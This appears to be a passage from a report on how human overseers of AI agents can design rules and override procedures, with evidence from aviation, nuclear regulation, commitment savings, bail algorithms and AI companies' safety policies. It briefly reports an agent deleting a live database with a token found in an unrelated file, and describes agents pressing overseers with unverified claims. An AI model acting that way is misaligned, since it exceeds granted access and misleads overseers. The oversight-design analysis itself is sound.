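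### Why a rule misfires

People write rules for the situations they have thought of, and they tend to think of dramatic ones. Before 1979, the American nuclear regulator concentrated on large pipe breaks, although a 1974 study had found that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. The Kemeny Commission concluded from that study's figures that an accident like the one at Three Mile Island was to be expected, because American reactors had already run for more than 400 reactor-years. An overseer might likewise write a rule for an AI agent's request to delete database tables, but none for gradual damage, such as the agent writing slightly wrong values into thousands of records.

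Most rules also rely on a proxy, something easy to observe that usually accompanies what matters. The pressurizer level was a proxy for the water in the reactor, and a fall in the index was a proxy for panic. The rule about the old tables uses deletion as a proxy for the loss of records, but an agent can also destroy records by emptying a table or overwriting its rows. The database team can remove the agent's rights to do either, though no list of forbidden commands covers every way to lose data. A nightly count of readable records, compared with the previous day's, is closer to what the overseer cares about.

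A rule can also make people less watchful. The students in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation missed far more events when they had a computer to monitor the gauges for them. A team that knows about the lock on the old tables may likewise read the overnight log less carefully. None of the three historical cases isolates this effect, and better rested staff may partly make up for it. The danger is greatest when the lock hasn't blocked anything for months, because people then have no recent reason to ask what it doesn't cover.

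### The landing rule that pilots ignore

Airlines require pilots to break off an unstable approach and climb away to try again, a manoeuvre called a go-around. An approach is unstable if the aircraft's speed, descent, path or configuration is outside set limits below a certain height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. Like V1, these limits are worked out on the ground so that the crew doesn't have to work them out in flight.

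Flight crews mostly disregard the rule that they must go around if an approach is unstable. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and that about 3 percent of those end in a go-around. The rest continue to a landing.

To find out why, Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, drew on a survey of 2,340 pilots. Pilots who had recently both made a go-around and landed from an unstable approach recalled one of the two events, chosen at random, and rated statements about it on a six-point scale.

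| Statement | Average among pilots recalling a go-around | Average among pilots recalling an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| I agree with my company's policy | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| I am confident in my ability to perform a go-around | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| We should not have made the decision we did | 1.43 | 4.15 |

The two groups agreed with the policy about equally and were equally confident that they could perform the manoeuvre, but they differed in how dangerous the approach had seemed. The policy exists partly for approaches whose danger isn't obvious to the crew, so a crew that follows it only when the approach feels dangerous loses most of the policy's protection. Hindsight may exaggerate the difference between the groups, because a pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less dangerous than it was.

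Pilots also told the researchers that the criteria were unrealistic. On average, they thought that an aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but that they could still correct its speed and rate of descent at around 500 feet. The Foundation's own guidance had undermined the limit by allowing pilots on one kind of approach to finish lining up with the runway as low as 300 feet.

Companies rarely enforced the rule either. Fewer than half of the pilots who recalled an unstable landing expected a reprimand for one. Blajev and Curtis describe managers as disengaged, partly because only 164 of 880 visitors to the managers' survey completed it. The low completion rate is weak evidence, since busy people ignore surveys for many reasons. Colleagues in the cockpit also mattered. Of the pilots who recalled a go-around, 56 percent remembered somebody prompting the crew to make one,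 compared with 13 percent of those who recalled an unstable landing.

Perfect compliance with the existing rule might not be desirable. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit. If all 400 unstable approaches ended in a go-around, about 40 would have such an outcome, compared with about one now. Some of the 388 landings were probably the safer choice. But crews use the same discretion on the most dangerous approaches, and the Foundation estimates that a go-around could have prevented 83 percent of the runway excursions it studied over 16 years.

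A couple of airlines reported compliance close to 100 percent, so the 3 percent figure isn't inevitable. Blajev and Curtis recommend more realistic criteria, automatic warnings, and a follow-up without punishment after every unstable landing. They would also let crews agree on some flexibility before the descent, when they aren't yet under pressure to land. For example, if the rule requires a go-around when the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, the crew could extend this to ten seconds for a long, dry runway, within conditions set by the company.

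### Savings contracts in the Philippines

Pilots who break their employer's rule may never have accepted it, but people also break commitments they chose themselves. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) tested this with a bank in the southern Philippines. The experiment began with 913 people, mostly women who managed a household budget. Marketers helped them plan how to save for an expense such as school fees, and gave them an ordinary savings account with a small opening balance.

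John offered a stricter account to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Its holders promised fixed deposits every week or two, and chose a penalty that would go to charity if they fell three deposits behind. The minimum penalty, 150 or 250 pesos depending on the savings goal, was about a day's wage. Of the 423 people offered the account, 114 accepted. Of those 114, 80 percent chose the minimum penalty and 63 (55 percent) defaulted.

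Of the 63 people who defaulted, 35 stopped immediately after the opening deposit. If the defaults had come from a constant weekly risk of a mishap over the 20 weeks, only about five people would have stopped then, so bad luck doesn't explain the defaults well. The contract also released people without penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a natural disaster or a move out of the bank's area, and nobody used this provision within six months.

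John's explanation is that people underestimated how strongly they would be tempted. As in the model by Amador and colleagues, β measures how much weight the later self gives to the future. The lower β is, the larger the penalty must be to keep the later self saving. People who overestimate their β choose a penalty that is too small. They then default and pay the penalty, which leaves them worse off than if they had never signed.

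A soft rule for an overseer can fail in the same way. Suppose an overseer expects the temptation to approve at 02:10 to be worth 4 units, and so adopts a rule that approving requires filling in a form, which takes 5 units of effort. If the temptation turns out to be worth 8, the overseer fills in the form and approves anyway. The rule has then added work without protecting the records, unless the form requires the overseer to look at something useful, such as the result of a test restore.

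The evidence for John's explanation is indirect. People whose survey answers showed more awareness of their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up, and those of them who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. But awareness is hard to measure with survey questions, and overconfidence about income or pressure from the marketers could also have led people into contracts that didn't suit them.

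People offered the contract still saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, which saved 27, and two thirds of those who completed their plans asked to sign up again. A company that looked only at the average would miss that most signers defaulted. Similarly, bad deletions can fall across a company even while several overseers lift their own rules every night.

John also reviews earlier studies of commitment contracts and finds that follow-through rates well below 50 percent are common. Follow-through is automatic only with hard binding, which removes the tempting option instead of leaving it available as soft binding does.

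### Safety commitments under competition

AI companies have also made precommitments, and competition has led some to loosen them. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

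Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, replaced that commitment. The new policy has a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary and says the changes keep what worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. Firstpost reports that the company was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

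OpenAI had loosened its own terms in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

Critics took Anthropic's revision as proof that such promises don't bind. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI developer's safety commitments worthless. Zvi also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

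Anthropic's reasons for removing its pause commitment in 2026 deserve some weight. If one company pauses while its competitors carry on, the pause may barely reduce the overall danger, and the most careful developer loses influence. On this view, the commitment was a rigid rule that no longer fitted the situation. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and Anthropic could have written then that the pause would apply only while competitors accepted similar limits. Invoking that condition in 2026 would have kept the commitment. Removing an unconditional promise once it became burdensome gives other people good reason to trust the next one less.

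If every company may loosen its safeguards when a competitor does, the least careful company can release all the others from their commitments. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the change and announce it slows this down, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the requirement.

Anthropic can still choose to pause without the old rule. For example, Amodei announced a delay to its next model's training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But a voluntary pause depends on what the company's leaders think at the time. The policy has also kept changing, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but it makes the policy a weak restraint on the people who can revise it.

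### Whether the remedies conflict

Many rules hold too firmly in some cases and are abandoned in others because they are too broad. Making such a rule easier or harder to lift helps with one problem but worsens the other, while narrowing it can help with both. A go-around rule that covered only dangerous approaches would send fewer safe flights around, and pilots would have less reason to ignore it. In the migration, a ban on all deletions would block the removal of temporary files, and the overseer would soon get used to lifting it. A ban on deleting old tables before a successful restore is easier to work under and more likely to stay in force through the night.

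After narrowing the rule, the overseer still has to decide how firmly it should hold. For deletions, the illustrative figures used earlier allow a rough estimate. Of 100 requests that fail the restore condition, about 16 are ruinous and would lose 100 units each if approved, while 84 are good. Suppose one of the good requests involves a real emergency, so refusing it loses E units, and refusing each of the other 83 loses 1 unit. A rule that nobody can lift then loses 83 + E units.

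Now suppose the overseer can lift the rule freely and judges no better than Anthropic's testers. They would approve 86.4 percent of the ruinous requests and, as before, refuse 3 percent of the good ones. The expected loss is about

1,382 + 0.03(83 + E).

The two losses are equal when E is about 1,340, so the freely lifted rule is better only if the emergency would do more than 13 times as much harm as a ruinous deletion. Few emergencies are both that severe and solvable only by deleting tables immediately. But if a rule prevents people from restarting a hospital's records system or a reactor's cooling, refusing to lift it in an emergency could easily do that much harm, so the company needs a reliable way to make legitimate exceptions.

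Most overseers of agents are probably more likely to abandon a rule than to do harm by keeping it. They can often edit their own rules in seconds, the agent keeps asking, and lifting a rule ends the interruption. Many users of Claude Code have already loosened their settings with very broad allow-rules. The figures for pilots and savers suggest the same tendency, though neither group was supervising software. We can't tell from the cases of rigid rules how often such rules do harm, because people remember those cases for their consequences. When software enforces a rule overnight and nobody on duty can change it, as with the 40-gigabyte stop, the rule is unlikely to collapse, and the bigger concern is whether it fits the situation.

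A team can learn which problem it has by following up every time somebody lifts a rule, much as Blajev and Curtis recommend for unstable landings. Suppose the team lifts the restore rule 30 times and no records are lost. If 16 percent of those deletions had been ruinous, the chance of seeing no losses would be about half a percent, so the danger is probably lower than 16 percent. But if 2 percent were ruinous, the chance would be about 55 percent, and a 2 percent danger is still enough to justify the rule. The team also has to follow up the requests that the rule refused, because a customer who couldn't place an order at three in the morning may have gone elsewhere.

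## Override procedures

An override is a recognised way to depart from a precommitment in a particular case. For example, a lock that prevents the deletion of old tables is no real constraint if the overseer can lift it with one tap at 02:10, but if nobody can lift it, it stays in place even on a night when it does more harm than deletion would. A useful override procedure allows overrides in real emergencies and refuses most other requests, without relying on overseers to judge much better at night than people usually do.

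### A price for departing from the rule

Economists encountered this problem in central banking. A government is tempted to allow inflation for a short-term boost to employment, and because the public expects it to give in, it gets the inflation without the boost. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but such a banker does too little when a severe shock hits the economy. In 1992 Susanne Lohmann proposed letting the government keep the power to dismiss the banker, with a fixed penalty for using it.

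The fixed cost of dismissing the banker separates small shocks from large ones. Suppose the banker would prefer not to respond to shocks at all, ignoring a shock of size s loses the government s² units, and dismissing the banker loses it 9. The government would tolerate the banker's inaction after a shock of 2, which loses 4 units, but not after a shock of 4, which loses 16. The dividing line is a shock of 3. The banker can work this out too, and after a shock of 4 will respond just enough to bring the government's loss down to 9. In Lohmann's model, the power to dismiss therefore changes policy in extreme cases without the government having to use it.

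If the government could depart from the rule without penalty, it would step in after every shock, and the public would have no reason to expect low inflation. In a later article, Lohmann argues that the penalty for overriding an institution is in practice neither zero nor infinite, and that it comes from audiences who may punish a broken commitment. An override log therefore adds no such penalty if nobody reads it. The penalty can also be too high. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, name the penalty for going back on a commitment as a key reason policymakers avoid strong ones. A team may likewise refuse to adopt a strict deletion rule if breaking it, even when necessary, would end somebody's career.

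With approvals, a fixed cost sorts requests by how much seems to be at stake. Take the 100 requests from the earlier estimate that fail the restore condition. Sixteen are ruinous and would lose 100 units each, 83 are harmless and would gain 1 unit each, and one is a real emergency worth E units. Suppose using the override costs the overseer 10 units. That is too much to pay for a gain of 1 unit, even with another 8 units of temptation to go back to bed, so the overseer considers it only when a request looks like an emergency. Suppose two of the ruinous requests do, and that the overseer judges no better than Anthropic's testers. The expected loss is

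83 + 0.03E + 2(0.864)(100) + 10(0.97 + 1.728) ≈ 283 + 0.03E.

If the emergency is worth more than about 206 units, this is better than a rule nobody can lift. When overseers can lift the rule freely, that threshold is about 1,340 units. The threshold is lower here because 97 of the 100 requests no longer depend on the overseer's judgment, although the overseer is no better at spotting danger.

The advantage disappears if ruinous requests can easily pass for emergencies. If all 16 passed, the expected loss would be about 1,613 + 0.03E, which is worse than letting overseers lift the rule freely. As with the rule's trigger, the evidence of an emergency should therefore come from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the disk monitor.

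The timing of the effort an override requires also matters. Strotz's overseer gave a weight of 0.6 to anything six hours away, so at 02:10 a report that takes 10 units of effort feels like only 6 if it isn't due until morning. That is less than the 9 units that lifting the rule seems to offer, so the report alone wouldn't deter the overseer. But a long form beforehand would use up minutes needed in a real emergency. A reasonable compromise is to require a phone call to a colleague before the deletion and a full report after it.

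### Nuclear operators and pilots

A nuclear plant's licence and technical specifications limit how its staff may run the reactor. Since 1983, the American regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) has allowed a plant to take reasonable action outside those limits in an emergency. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent action within the limits that would give adequate or equivalent protection. A newer set of federal reactor rules contains the same test.

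Paragraph (y) requires approval by, at a minimum, a licensed senior operator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft published for comment, explains that a senior operator is the lowest rank that may approve a departure. If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them, and they don't need an operator's licence or the agreement of someone who has one. An industry template from 2004 required the emergency director to get a licensed operator's approval, which the commission treated as stricter than the regulation. Under section 50.72 of the same regulations, the plant must report the departure to the commission as soon as practical and within an hour.

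The regulation allows a fast decision, but it can move that decision from the person who knows the reactor best to the person with the highest rank. The industry template is a better model for the migration, because stopping the copying usually leaves enough time to reach a second person.

A separate clause covers national security emergencies. According to the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, only an act of Congress or an order or directive from the president can establish such an emergency, so the plant cannot declare one itself. A company could similarly keep the overseer from deciding what counts as an emergency by allowing override requests only when the monitoring system shows that the service is about to fail.

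Pilots have broader authority. Under 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), the pilot in command has the final say over operating the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency", without anyone else's agreement. The pilot must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report if the agency asks for one. A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also notify controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

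It makes sense to let a pilot act alone in an emergency, since the pilot may have only seconds to decide and no one better placed to judge. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, although the eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives the same authority to people who fly drones from the ground. An overseer whose agent is suspended has more time than a pilot and can usually call a colleague, so the case for letting the overseer act alone is weaker.

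### Break-glass access

Hospitals limit who can open a patient's records, but a doctor treating an unconscious stranger may need them immediately. Many record systems therefore offer break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes a version in which a clinician may override the normal controls in a true emergency but must give a justification. The system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it afterwards. Companies keep similar emergency accounts for their computer systems, typically administrator logins that nobody uses day to day and that alert the team when used.

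Some designs allow only narrow overrides. In the drug trial described in *A management system for randomized clinical trials*, only the principal investigator can look up whether a participant is taking metformin or a placebo, and only for a major medical condition or a hospital admission. The software records every entry. *Heart disease severity level identification system on Hyperledger consortium network* proposes an emergency team that sets a start and end time for each period of access, with extra time if staff need to add treatment information.

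For the migration, the company could create a credential that can delete old tables and give it to the on-call database engineer. Accessing the credential would alert the whole database team. It has to be stored somewhere the agent can't search, because the agent at PocketOS deleted the live database with a token it found in an unrelated file.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as employment, policing and medical devices. An agent that moves a customer database would not normally fall into this category.

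The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to decide not to use it in any particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene or to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The article doesn't require them to give a reason or file a report.

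The EU AI Act's two-person check covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where under EU or national law it is considered disproportionate. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and to include the person operating the system.

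Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

The article protects a person's power to reject what an AI system does, but it doesn't require that the person be able to approve everything the system proposes. It therefore seems compatible with a lock on approvals that nobody can lift overnight. A lock that prevented people from stopping the system would be much harder to defend.

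| Provision | Who may act | Ground | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | A licensed senior operator, or someone more senior if available | Immediate need to protect the public, with no adequate action within the rules apparent | Report to the regulator within an hour |
| 14 CFR 91.3(b) | The pilot in command, alone | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action | Written report if the FAA asks |
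| Hospital break-glass access | A clinician | True emergency | Justification, automatic log, later review |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | The people assigned to oversight | Any particular situation | The article requires no report |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two competent people | A remote biometric match | No action unless both confirm it |

### Do overrides improve decisions?

The best evidence comes from people who may override a computer's recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of those where it recommended detention.

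These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's shift system, which assigned judges to defendants almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases helped to show how that whole group would behave. The researchers used these patterns to estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge. Without these estimates, using only best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent.

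The study estimates that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69 percent did worse than releasing the same share of defendants at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. But 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, so a ban on overrides would have prevented some good decisions.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges. The two groups didn't differ in years of experience, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The groups seem to differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which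 another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

A judge's performance in the first half of their cases helped to predict their performance in the second, but each judge in the sample had at least 100 cases. An overseer who lifts a rule three times a year will never build up a record that long. A company therefore can't rely on past performance to decide who gets override powers, and the procedure has to work for someone of unknown skill.

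Evidence from other fields is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues report that Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations made worse hires overall. Another study they cite found that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. Selection is a problem here too, because managers who override often may have had weaker applicants to choose from, and a company sees the performance only of the people it hired.

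Overseers can partly avoid this problem. If a team refuses to delete the old tables, somebody can check later whether deletion would have been safe. An approved deletion may destroy the evidence needed to judge it, so the team should keep a list of what each deleted table contained.

### When exceptions become routine

Hospital logs show how an emergency procedure can become routine. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions, and found that staff used these in ways "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian figures in which about 45 percent of users authorised themselves to open patient records, and accessed about half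 of 100,000 records this way.

If half of all records require an exception, the normal access rules probably don't fit how hospitals work, and the exceptions alone don't show that staff were careless or curious. A log records that a nurse opened a file, but not whether a patient needed help, or when someone should have overridden the rules and didn't. Whatever the cause, a log with so many exceptions is nearly useless for finding misuse, because a reviewer would have to pick out a few improper entries from thousands of similar ones.

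### What an override should require

A second reviewer in the same position as the first adds little. Two reviewers who each independently catch 13.6 percent of dangerous requests would together catch about 25 percent, and fewer if the same message from the agent misleads both. The on-call engineer would be a better choice, because they aren't responsible for finishing the migration and could check the restore log before reading the agent's explanation. If the engineer stopped half of the false emergencies that the overseer would let through and none of the real ones, the override in the earlier calculation would be worthwhile for emergencies above about 117 units instead of 206.

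If an override form asks only for a written reason, the overseer can satisfy it with a word such as "urgent". Specific questions based on the nuclear rule are harder to evade. The form should ask what harm deletion would prevent in the next hour, which permitted actions might also prevent it, and why they won't work. It should also ask what has happened that the evening's decision didn't allow for. The overseer has to answer without the agent's help, because an agent can produce a convincing justification for almost anything.

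Narrow scope is the most dependable safeguard because it limits the damage even when both people are wrong. An override might cover one named table for fifteen minutes, after which the rule applies again automatically. If an override instead switches off the whole rule until someone remembers to restore it, the agent could delete a second table an hour later without further approval.

Reviewing overrides afterwards provides the audience that Lohmann thinks a commitment needs, but scrutiny alone doesn't improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. People under scrutiny may choose the answer that is easier to defend. The economist Albright found that recommendations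 for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, which fits the idea that a recommendation protects a judge from blame for a mistake. If a company investigates only overrides that end badly, its overseers will learn to follow the rule even when it is causing harm. Reviewers should judge an override by what the overseer knew at the time, and should sometimes ask why nobody overrode the rule.

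Counting overrides shows when the problem is in the rule. Suppose a team expects one real emergency in every 100 requests that its rule refuses. The chance of three or more emergencies in 50 refusals would be about 1.4 percent, so three overrides in 50 refusals should require the team to rewrite something. If the overrides were justified, the rule is too broad and needs an exception; if they weren't, the override is too easy to use. Without a fixed limit on overrides, the team may get used to the exceptions, as the hospital staff apparently did.

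None of the studies compares these five requirements. A small team that can't manage all of them should probably start with narrow scope and the count, because neither depends on anyone being alert in the middle of the night.

### Overrides towards caution

An overseer who wants to stop the run, refuse something a rule allows or keep a lock on for longer should not need a form or a second person, because if the decision is wrong, it is usually easy to correct in the morning. In the earlier example, where a needless pause lost 1 unit and letting a faulty run continue lost 100, it was worth stopping whenever the chance of a fault was above 1 percent. If the effort of stopping and explaining the decision added a loss of 10 units, the overseer would wait until the chance was above 11 percent. Petrov had no formal override and had to break his instructions, which overseers shouldn't have to do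 to pause an agent.

The cautious choice isn't always obvious, even when one option is to shut down a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes situations in which obeying a limit would force an unnecessary shutdown or change in power with no benefit to health and safety. The commission can then choose not to enforce the limit for a specified time. Under the commission's *Revisions to Staff Guidance for Implementing NRC Policy on Notices of Enforcement*, staff should still consider enforcement action over the root causes. This is a useful model for handling a rule that causes trouble but not an emergency.

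Caution can also harm someone other than the person being cautious. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant avoids blame for a new crime, but the defendant loses their freedom and perhaps their job. Angelova and colleagues studied a city where 15.9 percent of released defendants committed misconduct. They estimated that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone, which implies that the detained defendants were no riskier on average than the released ones.

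Stopping the migration while the agent is switching customers from the old tables to the new ones would be dangerous. Some parts of the service would write to one set and some to the other, and the two would soon hold different data. Overseers should remain free to use the stop button, but during the switch it should finish or reverse the current step before halting. The team also needs to log and count these stops, because an attacker could use them to keep the company from ever completing an important repair, and a nervous overseer could do the same by accident.

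### Two overrides at 02:10

Suppose the company bans deleting any old table before a successful restore, but allows an override if the overseer and the on-call engineer both agree that the nuclear-style test is met. The engineer holds the credential and deletes the table personally, so the agent never gets permission to delete it. Each override covers only named tables and expires after fifteen minutes. Someone outside the migration team reviews it the next day.

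In the first case, the agent asks to delete the old tables because the disk will be full in ten minutes, and says it has verified the copy. The overseer calls the engineer and writes "disk nearly full, copy verified", and the engineer agrees. This override is unjustified because the evening's decision already allowed for the disk filling up, and stopping the copying would have kept the service running for hours without destroying anything. Also, only the agent had claimed that the copy was verified, and nobody had restored the backup. If the copy turns out to be complete, the company was lucky, and the reviewer should still record the override as a mistake.

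In the second case, the copying has already stopped, but free space is still falling by 2 gigabytes a minute. A fault in the company's own service is flooding the database with error records, and the engineer can't stop it quickly without shutting the service down. There are 20 gigabytes left at 02:10. The engineer orders more storage at 02:12, but the provider needs half an hour to add it.

One of the old tables holds 60 gigabytes of saved search results. The engineer confirms from the service's code that the service can rebuild them from customer records in other tables. At 02:15, with 10 gigabytes left, the two agree to delete only that table. The database now has enough space until 02:50, and the new storage arrives at 02:42.

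This override is justified even though nobody has tested the backup. The table had to be deleted immediately, no permitted action would have kept the service running, and the table held no unique records. The override would still have been justified if searches had run slowly the next day. The reviewer should mainly conclude that the rule was too broad, because it protected a table the company could rebuild just as strictly as it protected the only set of customer records. Before the next migration, the team should list the tables it can rebuild and exempt them from the rule.
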